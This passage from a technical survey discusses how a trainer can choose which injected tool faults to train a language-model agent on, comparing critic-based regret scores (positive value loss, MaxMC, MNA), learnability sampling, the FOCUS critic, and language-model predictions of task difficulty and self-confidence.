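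Failures often take longer than successes, because agents in difficulty tend to make more calls. Scoring each fault on whichever rollouts finish first would avoid the idle time, but it could overstate the agent's success rate. A fault with five quick successes and three slow failures would look like one the agent always solves until the failures finished. Before dropping a fault, the trainer should wait for all its rollouts or count the unfinished ones as unknown.

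Episodes also differ in how many tokens they use, which the allocation methods above don't account for because their budgets count rollouts. If a rollout under fault i uses $c_i$ tokens and the budget is in tokens, the same derivation makes $n_i$ proportional to $\sigma_i/\sqrt{c_i}$. If two faults are equally noisy but one uses four times as many tokens per episode, it should get half as many rollouts.

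## Can the errors of a value function stand in for regret?

The allocation methods above count successes, so each complete episode contributes a single pass or fail. Some training algorithms get more information from an episode because they include a *critic* (or *value function*), a model V(s) that learns to predict the expected final reward from an intermediate state s. If the only reward is 1 for success, V(s) estimates the agent's chance of succeeding from s. A 50-call episode gives 50 predictions, and a trainer can compare each one with what happened afterwards.

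Those comparisons need no extra episodes, which makes value error a tempting score. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), a curriculum method for simulated worlds, originally kept the levels where the critic's average absolute error was largest. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) describes PLR's scores as depending only on the last episode on a level and the policy that produced it. Scoring 500 faults would take about 0.2 billion tokens with one rollout each, compared with 1.7 billion with eight rollouts each.

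Absolute error also had some early success. When Jiang compared scores for choosing levels in Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games, only the critic's absolute error and its one-step prediction error helped consistently in two example games. But a critic can be wrong in either direction, and its absolute error doesn't generally correspond to regret. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) argued that choosing levels by absolute error may train the critic quickly but push the agent towards high-variance policies in the long run, and they proposed two replacements.

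### Positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo

Both scores start from the critic's predictions at the T steps of an episode. The one-step error at step t is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that step and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. *Positive value loss* adds up the errors from each step onwards, sets negative totals to zero, and averages over the episode:

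$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \max\left(\sum_{k=t}^{T-1} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k,\; 0\right)$$

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead the sum looks. When γ and λ are both 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the inner sum is just the final return minus V(s_t). *Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) replaces that final return with $R_{\max}$, the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level:

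$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\big)$$

Suppose an agent has to refund an order in six calls, and the payment service times out on the third.

| Situation before the call | Critic's prediction |
|---|---|
| Start of the task | 0.8 |
| Customer found | 0.8 |
| Order found, refund ready to send | 0.9 |
| Refund call has timed out | 0.3 |
| Status check shows that no refund went through | 0.4 |
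| Second refund tool found | 0.6 |

If the last call succeeds, the return exceeds the six predictions by 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. With γ and λ at 1, positive value loss is the average of these differences, 0.37, and more than three quarters of it comes from the three steps after the timeout. MaxMC is also 0.37, because the best return is now 1.

If the last call fails, every prediction was too high and positive value loss is zero. MaxMC is still 0.37 if the agent has solved this task under this fault before. If it never has, $R_{\max}$ is 0 and MaxMC is −0.63. One episode can therefore give a positive value loss of 0.37 or zero depending on its last call, much as a single pass or fail does. (With a smaller λ, the failed episode would score slightly above zero, because the critic's prediction rises at several points along the way.)

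Positive value loss and MaxMC would both be sensible scores if the critic were exact. From a state with a true success chance v, the return exceeds the critic's prediction by 1 − v with probability v, so positive value loss averages v(1 − v). If v stays at the pass rate p until the end of the episode, this average equals learnability, p(1 − p). An exact critic's predictions average p over many rollouts, so MaxMC averages 1 − p on any level the agent has solved at least once. This equals regret if an ideal agent would always succeed.

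That last condition can fail when outcomes depend on chance. In the earlier example of a server that stays down 60% of the time, one lucky success sets $R_{\max}$ to 1, and MaxMC averages 0.6 for an agent that already does as well as possible. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues also call positive value loss a highly biased estimate of regret, because its targets depend on the current policy, which may be far from the best one. More generally, *PACE* (2026) notes that scores based on complete returns avoid the errors that critic-based scores take from the critic, but add variance and cost.

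### What the scores select in practice

Rutherford and colleagues tested whether these scores find levels that an agent can sometimes solve. They used JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot crosses a small map to reach a goal, sensing walls only through LiDAR (laser distance readings). They ran the best agent trained by PLR with MaxMC on random maps and collected 2,500 of them, divided evenly into ten bins by the agent's success rate. They then ran the agent on these maps again, for 512 steps in each of ten parallel copies, and compared the scores with success rate and learnability.

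MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that maps the robot had already mastered ranked alongside learnable ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor value estimates are the cause, since the robot sees too little of its surroundings to judge its chances well.

A simple calculation supports this explanation. Suppose the critic can't tell levels apart and always predicts 0.7. With γ and λ at 1, positive value loss averages 0.3p, so it rises with the pass rate p. MaxMC is 0.3 on every level the agent has ever solved. The table compares this critic with an exact one whose prediction stays at the pass rate throughout the episode. It assumes the agent has already solved the level at least once.

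| Pass rate | PVL, exact critic | PVL, critic stuck at 0.7 | MaxMC, exact critic | MaxMC, critic stuck at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

If the critic has no information about the fault, positive value loss measures how often the agent succeeds instead of learnability. Tool faults are likely to cause this problem because the agent usually can't predict them. In the refund example, the critic makes its first three predictions before the timeout, so they can only reflect average success over all the faults that might occur. If a fault occurs at the thirtieth of 50 calls, most of the episode's average comes from steps before it.

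The levels that accumulated during training were no more learnable. The next table gives averages over training for PLR, ACCEL (a variant that also makes small random changes to high-scoring levels), and Sampling For Learnability (SFL), the method Rutherford and colleagues propose instead.

| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stored by PLR, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% |
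| Stored by PLR, MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% |
| Stored by ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% |
| Stored by ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% |
| All random levels that SFL scored | 0.01 | 69% |
| Levels that SFL selected | 0.22 | 59% |

The value-based methods ended up with levels about as learnable as random ones. This may be partly because some stored levels were old, and a level stops being learnable once the agent masters it. But age can't explain the result for the 2,500 maps, because every score there came from the same agent at the same time.

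### Sampling For Learnability

SFL estimates learnability, p(1 − p), directly instead of scoring levels with the critic. By default, it generates 5,000 random levels, runs the current policy on each for 2,000 steps, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest estimated learnability. The agent then trains for 50 rounds on an equal mix of these and new random levels before SFL scores another 5,000. The settings vary by environment. In Minigrid, a standard grid maze, each refresh scored 25,000 levels.

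Rutherford and colleagues compared training methods by sampling 10,000 solvable levels, running each trained agent ten times on every one, and selecting the levels where that agent did worst. They then reran the agent on those levels and reported only the new results, which avoids the selection bias described earlier. On JaxNav with one robot, all the methods had similar average success over the full set, but SFL did better on the worst levels. It also did better than the value-based methods with four robots and in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with changing rules. In the ordinary maze, SFL did best on the worst levels, while most methods were about equal on a set of hand-designed tests.

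The only method that matched SFL on JaxNav was an artificial one that chose levels by failure rate after every unsolvable level had been removed. Removing those levels makes failure rate close to true regret. The method did badly when unsolvable levels were included. The problem therefore seems to lie in estimating regret through a critic, and regret itself remains a reasonable target. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) cites the finding as its reason for choosing levels by learnability in Craftax, a survival game, though its experiments mainly test a language model that writes the levels.

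SFL depends on rollouts that take little compute. With one robot, each refresh used 5,000 × 2,000 = 10 million simulation steps, while the 50 training rounds between refreshes used about 6.6 million. The scoring still took less time than the weight updates because JaxNav runs thousands of copies in parallel on a graphics processor. At the same ratio, a language-model training run of 45,000 episodes, the size of Bench2Robust's, would need about 69,000 more for scoring. All the evidence for SFL also comes from deterministic worlds with pass-or-fail outcomes, where p(1 − p) reflects only the agent's inconsistency and never an unreliable server.

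### Looking for disappointment instead

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) keeps the critic but changes which of its errors count. Positive value loss is high when the agent does better than predicted, whereas a hard level should usually make it do worse. MaxMC can give a high score only after at least one success. The paper's score, *Maximised Negative Advantage* (MNA), is high when the critic predicted success at some point and the agent then fell short.

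For each step t and each look-ahead n, the score compares the best prospect the critic saw along the way with where the agent ended up:

$$\hat{G}_t^{(n)} = \max_{0 \le j \le n} E_t^{(j)} - E_t^{(n)}$$

Here $E_t^{(j)}$ is the critic's prediction j steps later plus any reward collected since step t, both discounted to step t by γ. MNA averages over look-aheads, with weights set by λ, and then over all steps in the episode. Mead and colleagues derive this from a lower bound on regret. In a deterministic world, an ideal agent could repeat the same actions to reach the most promising state again, so its expected return is at least the value of that state.

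In the failed refund episode, the highest value the critic predicts from each step to the end is 0.9 for the first three steps and 0.6 for the last three. The final return is 0, so the score is the average of these values, 0.75. If the agent had succeeded, the score would have been zero. This is the reverse of how positive value loss behaves. An uninformed critic also has the opposite effect on this score. If the critic always predicts 0.7, this version of the score averages 0.7(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it rises with the failure rate and is highest for impossible levels.

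Mead and colleagues therefore set MNA to zero on any level the agent has never solved. This excludes unrecoverable faults, but it also excludes rarely recovered ones until the agent first recovers from them. The lower bound has another problem when a fault comes without warning. The critic's estimate of 0.9 before the timeout was for the refund task in general, and perhaps no policy can reach 90% once the payment service fails. In that case, MNA roughly measures the damage the fault did, so it is closer to the fault effect than to regret.

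In 13×13 mazes, MNA outperformed both older scores with PLR and with ACCEL, over eight training runs. The difference was larger when Mead and colleagues added a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore the door, but in a few it blocks the only path. PLR did extremely poorly here with the older scores, but with MNA it was the best of the methods that don't train a level generator. SFL also did poorly, and Mead and colleagues suggest that the final outcome alone may contain too little information when a few levels are much harder than the rest. Faults could produce the same pattern, because most tasks may have an easy way around a broken tool and a few may not.

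This result conflicts with the case for SFL, even though the two papers share three authors. MNA also needs far fewer rollouts per level than estimating a success rate does. But all of its tests were in grid mazes, where a critic is easy to train.

### Training a critic for a language-model agent

Group-relative training has no critic to estimate value, so a trainer who wants to use value error must first build one. *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) does so for agents that make dozens of tool calls. The critic was a separate model, with 9 billion parameters for an agent of the same size and 4 billion for a 27-billion-parameter agent. Running it took one data-centre GPU on top of the six to eight already in use.

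FOCUS chooses points in an episode from which to run extra continuations, rather than choosing tasks or faults, so that the critic learns where its predictions are wrong. The candidate points are *compactions*, where the agent replaces its long history with a summary and the software can later resume from the saved state. The rule for choosing a point is relevant here because it is a careful attempt to estimate value error from a few outcomes.

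Suppose the critic predicts success with probability v from some state. FOCUS treats the prediction as a Beta prior with mean v that counts as much as κ rollouts. After N continuations with average outcome $\bar{G}$, the updated estimate and the expected squared error of the critic are

$$\mu = \frac{\kappa v + N\bar{G}}{\kappa + N}, \qquad \hat{e}^2 = (v-\mu)^2 + \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa + N + 1}$$

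The first part of $\hat{e}^2$ is the squared distance between the critic's value, v, and the updated estimate, μ. The second is the remaining uncertainty about the true value. If v is 0.8, κ is 1 and two continuations have both failed, μ is 0.8/3, or 0.27, and the squared error is 0.284 + 0.049, or 0.33. If both had succeeded, μ would be 0.93 and the squared error 0.03.

FOCUS then estimates how much one more continuation would reduce the error of the combined estimate:

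$$g = \frac{2\kappa^2\hat{e}^2 + (N-\kappa)\,\mu(1-\mu)}{(\kappa+N)^3}$$

It runs the next continuation from the state with the highest g, updates the numbers and chooses again. In the example, g is 0.032 after two failures and 0.005 after two successes, so the surprising state is much more likely to get the next continuation. After only one failure, g was 0.060. The denominator makes g fall as outcomes accumulate, even if the critic is still badly wrong, because by then the outcomes give a good estimate on their own.

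Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues tested several rules for choosing which states to sample, using the average of 16 continuations as the true value. FOCUS's rule reduced the error faster than choosing states at random, even when the starting critic was random or always gave the same prediction. Choosing the states with the largest raw error performed poorly. Raw error stays high wherever the critic is wrong, so that rule probably keeps sampling states whose value is already clear.

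They also found that value error shrinks when the critic's own later predictions are used as the target. Suppose the critic predicts 0.95 at every compaction and the episode fails. With FOCUS's settings, the squared error is 0.90 at the last compaction, 0.23 at the one before, and 0.06 and 0.01 at the two before that, although the prediction and the outcome were the same each time. FOCUS therefore selects states using actual outcomes. A trainer who scores a fault early in a long episode should also use actual outcomes, or the score will depend on how many steps remained.

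### How well FOCUS worked

The experiments compared FOCUS with GRPO and with VinePPO, which estimates the values of intermediate states by running fresh continuations from them instead of training a critic. All three had the same generation budget per training step. BrowseComp-Plus tests answering research questions from a fixed set of documents, DeonticBench tests applying tax law and airline rules to particular cases, and LocBench tests finding the files in a software project that need changing. The table gives accuracy on held-out tasks, for the 9-billion-parameter agent unless otherwise noted.

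| Benchmark | GRPO | VinePPO | FOCUS | FOCUS minus GRPO (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 48.2% | 46.6% | 55.4% | +7.2 (2.4 to 12.1) |
| DeonticBench | 52.4% | 49.4% | 56.5% | +4.1 (0.6 to 7.7) |
| LocBench, top file | 70.1% | 67.8% | 72.4% | +2.3 (−1.2 to 8.1) |
| LocBench, top five files | 80.5% | 79.3% | 80.5% | 0.0 (−2.3 to 2.3) |
| DeonticBench, 27 billion | 74.3% | 74.9% | 76.3% | +2.0 (−1.2 to 5.3) |

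Only the first two intervals exclude zero. The intervals come from resampling the results, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ. The gains also reflect several changes combined, since FOCUS uses its critic to credit each segment of an episode separately. Late in training, the GRPO agents made far fewer tool calls and often submitted an answer straight after a compaction. Segment-level credit may have prevented this in FOCUS, regardless of how the continuations were chosen.

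A separate comparison on DeonticBench varied only that rule. Choosing states at random gave 52.7%, barely above GRPO. TRACE, which favours states likely to produce both successes and failures, gave 55.9%, and the difference from FOCUS's 56.5% could easily be noise. The two rules rank states identically after a single outcome if κ is 1 and they use the same predictions. Targeting surprising states appears to help, but there's little sign that estimating the critic's error works better than looking for mixed outcomes.

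### An informative fault or a poor critic?

For pass-or-fail outcomes, the average squared error of a prediction v splits exactly into two parts. If the true success rate from that state is p and the outcome is R, then

$$E[(R-v)^2] = p(1-p) + (p-v)^2$$

One part of the value function's error is learnability, and the other is the critic's own mistake. For example, the critic might predict 0.8 after each of four faults because it hasn't yet learned to tell them apart.

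| Fault | True success rate | Learnability | Critic's mistake | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As mild as predicted | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Recoverable half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Rarely recovered | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Unrecoverable | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The largest error here is on the fault where the critic is most wrong, and that fault offers the agent nothing to learn. Once the critic has learned the true rates, only the learnability column remains and the order changes completely. The same score therefore means different things early and late in training. Neither part of the score is regret, because neither includes the best success rate that any policy could achieve.

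Separating the two parts requires at least two independent outcomes from the same state. Half the squared difference between them, $(R_1-R_2)^2/2$, averages p(1 − p), while the product of the two errors, $(R_1-v)(R_2-v)$, averages (p − v)². For a prediction of 0.8, two failures give 0 and 0.64, which suggests that the error comes from the critic's prediction. One success and one failure give 0.5 and −0.16, which suggests that it comes from variation in the fault's outcomes. These estimates are right on average but extremely noisy for any single fault, so judging one fault reliably takes about as many rollouts as estimating its pass rate, and the advantage of needing only one episode is lost.

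Other checks take less compute. A trainer with one rollout for each of 500 faults can sort the faults by the critic's prediction, divide them into ten groups of 50, and compare each group's average prediction with the share of its rollouts that succeeded. That share has a standard error of at most about 7 percentage points, so the comparison can reveal a badly miscalibrated critic, but not which faults it misjudges. The trainer can also train the critic further while leaving the agent unchanged. If the critic's error on fresh rollouts then falls, the improvement must come from the critic, because the faults are exactly as learnable as before.

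The critic's prediction may be a better measure than its error. The trainer knows which fault she is about to inject and can include it in the critic's input while withholding it from the agent. The critic's prediction at the start of the episode, v, then estimates the pass rate under that fault, and v(1 − v) estimates the fault's learnability before any rollout. Rutherford and colleagues note that a version of ProCuRL replaces measured success rates with the agent's value function in this way. Nobody appears to have tried it on tool faults.

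Such a prediction could also serve as the prior for a fault's pass rate, as FOCUS uses one for a state. The number of rollouts it saves depends on κ, the prior's weight. FOCUS sets κ to 1 in every experiment, which Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues describe as a choice rather than a measurement of the critic's accuracy. With κ at 1, the critic would replace at most one of the eight rollouts for each fault, or 500 of the 4,000 episodes.

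## Can a language model judge a fault's difficulty without running the agent?

A critic has to learn from the agent's own episodes before its predictions are useful. A general-purpose language model could instead read a description of the task and the fault and estimate how hard the combination is, without running any episodes. If these estimates were accurate, a trainer could score 500 faults with the resources needed to run about 50 episodes.

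The simplest approach is to ask a model for a difficulty rating or a success probability. A model can also answer narrower questions, such as how much specialist knowledge a task needs, and a regression can turn the answers into a difficulty estimate. The same kind of regression can use text embeddings, the lists of numbers that VIP used to find similar prompts, or token entropy, which measures how uncertain a language model is about each next token in a text about the task. If other agents have already attempted the task, their results also help predict how the current agent will do.

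All of these are predictions made before the run. *Task-to-Model Optimization for Enterprise LLM Coding Assistants* (Manoharan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with grades a model gives after reading the full transcript. Predicting is harder because easy and hard tasks can look alike in the opening prompt, but grading requires running the episode first.

### Item response theory

To pool results from many agents, researchers often use item response theory, a method from exam design. In its one-parameter form, each agent a has an ability $\theta_a$, each task t has a difficulty $\beta_t$, and the probability that the agent passes the task is

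$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma(\theta_a - \beta_t), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. One more unit of ability raises the pass rate to 73%, and one less lowers it to 27%. Researchers fit the abilities and difficulties to a table of passes and failures. The table can have gaps, because they can estimate how strong an agent is on the missing tasks from its results on the others.

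This would suit a curriculum well because the difficulties stay fixed while the agent's ability rises during training. A trainer who knew the difficulties would only have to track the agent's ability. Learnability, p(1 − p), would be highest for the faults whose difficulty matched that ability. But the formula assumes that the order of difficulty is the same for every agent. The difficulties also come from rollouts, so a trainer who wants to avoid rollouts on a new task has to predict its difficulty from a description.

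### Predicting difficulty from a description

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) is the broadest test of this idea on agent tasks. Krsteski and Meyer collected results from 497 agents, each a combination of a model and a scaffold, on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks covering software engineering, web navigation, function calling, cybersecurity, mathematics and other areas. They fitted a difficulty to every task with the one-parameter formula, rescaled the difficulties within each benchmark, and tried to predict them from text.

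Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning about each task. A smaller model then read this text, and at each position the researchers computed the entropy of its prediction for the next token,

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where p(v) is the probability of token v. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 when it is split evenly between two tokens. The regression used the average entropy along with its spread and how it changed over the text. The full version combined the entropies from five small models with their disagreements, an embedding of the reasoning, and some information about the task and benchmark.

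The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for a random one. The regression's training data included other tasks from the known benchmarks but none from the unseen ones.

| Information used | Known benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding | 0.107 | 0.017 |
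| Entropy, one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| Everything combined | 0.399 | 0.225 |

The combined predictor clearly contains some information about difficulty, but not much. In a separate comparison, four regression methods had correlations of 0.45 to 0.48 on known benchmarks and identified the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark about 68% of the time. On unseen benchmarks they were right 55 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Results varied so much across the unseen benchmarks that the correlation may have been close to zero on some.

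A trainer who builds a new set of tool faults is closer to the unseen case, because there is no record of hundreds of agents attempting those faults. She would have to run an agent on some of them before she could fit a regression to predict the difficulty of the rest.

Krsteski and Meyer estimate that predicting a task's difficulty takes about 25 times fewer tokens than measuring it. Their predictor uses about 40,000 tokens per task, compared with ten runs of 100,000 tokens each. For the agent in the running example, which needs eight rollouts of 426,000 tokens, prediction would use about 85 times fewer tokens, or 20 million for 500 faults instead of 1.7 billion. These ratios compare only token use, and the ten runs would give a far more accurate difficulty than the predictor does.

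They also suggest using the gap between observed and predicted difficulty to find defective tasks. A task that is much harder than predicted may be impossible, so a large positive gap could help flag an unrecoverable fault. They illustrate this with two tasks from SWE-bench Verified that an OpenAI audit had discussed. One had missing information in its description and was unexpectedly hard (a gap of +1.41). The other had probably been seen by models in training and was unexpectedly easy (−0.56). The illustration is less convincing than it looks because the predicted difficulty was 0.05 for both tasks, so the difference between the gaps comes entirely from the measured results.

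### Why a constant guess can score 0.715

Other work on predicting difficulty reports much more impressive numbers, largely because it uses a different measure, AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A useless predictor should get 0.5.

When the results come from many agents, a predictor can reach an AUC well above 0.5 without any information about the tasks. Suppose a strong agent passes 80% of the time and a weak one 20%, on every task, and both make the same number of attempts. A predictor that treats all tasks as equally hard always gives the strong agent the higher chance of passing. The strong agent produces 80% of the successes and the weak agent 80% of the failures, so the predictor correctly orders a random success and a random failure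 64% of the time. In another 32% of pairs, both results come from the same agent, and these ties count as half. The AUC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16, or 0.80.

On their real data, Krsteski and Meyer gave every task the same difficulty and got an AUC of 0.715. Giving every task its benchmark's average difficulty raised this to 0.806, even though all tasks within a benchmark still had the same difficulty. The fitted difficulties reached only 0.937. A trainer has just one policy at a time, so giving every task the same difficulty would yield an AUC of 0.5, and any AUC pooled across agents overstates how much the predictor would help.

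The criticism applies most directly to *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026), which used AUC as its main measure on four coding benchmarks. A language model read each task's problem, repository, tests and reference solution, then graded the task on 15 criteria, such as how easy it is to verify a solution. A linear regression predicted the task's difficulty from these grades and an embedding of the problem and solution.

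Their results remain informative because they include a baseline that predicts each agent's average success rate on every task. This baseline treats all tasks as equally difficult, so the gain over it comes from the task information. The upper limit in the table uses difficulties fitted to all the results, including those the predictor had to predict.

| Benchmark | Baseline AUC | Predictor AUC | Upper limit | Share of the gap closed |
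|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 | 54% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 | 41% |
| GSO (software optimisation) | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 | 35% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 | 30% |

An AUC of 0.841 therefore means the predictor closed about half of the gap between the AUC with no task information and the highest AUC the formula can reach. On benchmarks not used to fit the regression, the model-graded criteria raised AUC from 0.571 to 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and from 0.637 to 0.743 on GSO. Part of that gain may come from better estimates of the agents' abilities, because the baseline in these tests used each model's raw success rate on other benchmarks.

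Ge and colleagues also found that the graded criteria were less predictive when the grading model was given only the problem statement. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.786 with the problem statement alone and 0.845 with all the information. On GSO, the figures were 0.710 and 0.774. For a tool fault, a trainer should therefore give the predictor everything she knows, including which call will fail, how long the failure lasts, how the checker works and a sequence of calls that solves the task, but keep all of this from the agent.

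### Asking for a difficulty rating

Asking a model directly for a rating needs no regression or training data, but direct ratings were much less accurate in the best-known comparison of the two approaches. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), Tabib and Deedar asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to label 1,825 LeetCode programming problems as easy, medium or hard. GPT-4o matched the website's label 37.75% of the time, while LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, matched it 86% of the time.

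The comparison was unfair to GPT-4o. Tabib and Deedar removed numerical details such as input sizes from the problems GPT-4o read, but gave LightGBM those details and each problem's acceptance rate, the share of submitted solutions that were correct. That is a measured pass rate, so LightGBM was not predicting difficulty from the description alone. The labels also reflect difficulty for people, not for any particular model.

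Even so, GPT-4o did poorly. Only 385 of the problems were hard, so at least 720 must share one of the other two labels, and always choosing that label would be right at least 39% of the time. GPT-4o called 321 of the 385 hard problems easy. When Tabib and Deedar had it write 385 new problems that were meant to be hard, it later labelled 384 of them medium. If one model both invents faults and rates them, its ratings will probably depend heavily on how it writes.

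### Do agents know when they will fail?

A trainer can also prompt the policy to estimate its own chance of success, as one of the baselines in *DARE* (2026) does with a reply of at most 32 tokens. This estimate would be more useful than one of general difficulty if it reflected what this particular policy can do.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested how well models from three families could predict their own success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at ranking, except within the Claude family. In a second experiment, each model attempted nine tasks in a row and was told whether its earlier attempts had succeeded. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, but after eight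 tasks every model still put its chance of success above 50% on average. Most models improved only slightly at ranking the tasks.

Longer tasks gave similar results. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). Before each attempt, a second copy of the model explored the repository without changing anything and estimated the chance of success. These estimates had an AUC of 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. Each figure covers a single model, so differences in ability between agents don't inflate it. But the 95% intervals for the first two were roughly 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.5 to 0.8, so even these estimates may be little better than guessing.

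Gemini estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, but it solved 22% of the tasks. Polling the three models wouldn't have helped, because they all predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks and were right on only 13% of those. Asking after the agent had started work didn't reliably help either. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, confidence fell in most of the GPT and Claude runs, but by almost the same amount whether the run succeeded or failed.

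More recently, *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared predictions with pass rates from up to 32 attempts per task. It tested two 9-billion-parameter models and the much larger GLM-5.2 on two sets of terminal tasks, which an agent does by typing commands. The table covers the easier set, which has 100 tasks. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The last column gives the score for always predicting the model's true average pass rate.

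| Model | Success rate | Overconfidence (points) | Brier score | Brier score of a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

All three models did worse than the constant guess. Much of the error comes from overconfidence, which a trainer can correct by subtracting the average overconfidence from every prediction. This lowers the Brier score by the square of that average, to about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26. The corrected predictions are about as accurate as a constant guess, so they contain very little information about which tasks the model will solve. Also shrinking the predictions towards the average might improve their accuracy slightly more.

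The results for the small models matter most because those models are about the size of the agents in the fault-training experiments described earlier. None of these studies used a strong model to predict a weaker one's success, as a trainer probably would.

### Asking what the agent must learn first

The judgement that a language model makes need not be a difficulty. Pappalardo and colleagues asked a model, once before training, which tasks an agent would normally master before it could make progress on task m. The model also gave each of these prerequisites s a weight E(s, m). During training, the method combined the weights with the agent's current measured performance $\hat{P}_i(s)$ to estimate whether practising m would be productive:

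$$f_i(m) = E(\perp, m) + \sum_{s \neq m} E(s, m)\,\hat{P}_i(s)$$

Here E(⊥, m) is the weight for being learnable from scratch, and the weights for each task add up to 1. Suppose a permanent failure of the refund tool has two prerequisites, handling a brief timeout (weight 0.6) and using the second refund tool (weight 0.4). If the agent now succeeds at the first 90% of the time and the second 50% of the time, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. The estimate rises as the agent improves, even though the model's judgement never changes. It can also be high for a fault that the agent has never survived, where measured learnability and recent progress are both zero.

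Pappalardo and colleagues also made a second set of judgements, about which tasks would help with which others, and used them to favour tasks judged to help with many others. They tested both sets of judgements on 256 goals in Craftax, the survival game, with a small network as the agent. When only one goal mattered, the full method reached success rates of 44% for finding the dungeon, 17% for collecting 64 wood and 79% for placing a furnace. A curriculum based only on learning progress reached 2%, 0% and 0%, but it was at a disadvantage because it had no information about which other goals would help with the target.

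When all 256 goals mattered equally, the two methods ended with about the same results for an agent limited to basic actions. For an agent that could reuse whole behaviours it had already learned, the full method reached an average success rate of 31.3%, compared with 25.5% for the other method. Most of the benefit on single goals came from the judgements about which tasks help others. Adding the prerequisite judgements often helped the agent learn earlier, but it didn't consistently improve the final result. Craftax goals have an obvious order, since an agent needs wood before it can make a pickaxe, but the order of tool faults may be less obvious.

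### From tasks to faults

None of these predictors has been tried on injected faults. One reason a predictor that works on tasks could fail on faults is that general difficulty can differ from difficulty for the current policy. Suvarna and colleagues describe a task on which Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Difficulty also depends on the scaffold. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on the easier set was 43% with one scaffold and 25% with another.

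Item response theory handles some of this by giving each agent its own ability score, but a single score can't describe an agent that is good at one kind of recovery and bad at another. In the earlier study of silent write failures, one model nearly always checked whether its change had gone through and another never did. The model that checks could still be worse at handling rate limits, and then the faults' order of difficulty would differ between the two models. Training on faults is likely to widen these differences because it is meant to improve particular skills.

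The other reason is that difficulty depends on the task as well as the fault. If a trainer spreads 500 faults over 50 tasks, a predictor can get a respectable correlation just by estimating how hard each task is. It would then give a high difficulty to a harmless fault on a hard task. The descriptions of ten faults on the same task may differ by only one sentence, so their embeddings will be nearly identical even if one fault is trivial and another is fatal. Subtracting a predicted clean pass rate from a predicted faulty one doesn't solve this, because the difference contains the errors of both predictions.

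The trainer can settle some questions about a fault without predicting anything. A program can check whether the reference solution calls the broken tool. If it doesn't, the fault often won't trigger. A language model can read the tool descriptions and propose another route to the goal, and the trainer can run that route once. If it succeeds, the fault is recoverable.

### How many rollouts is a prediction worth?

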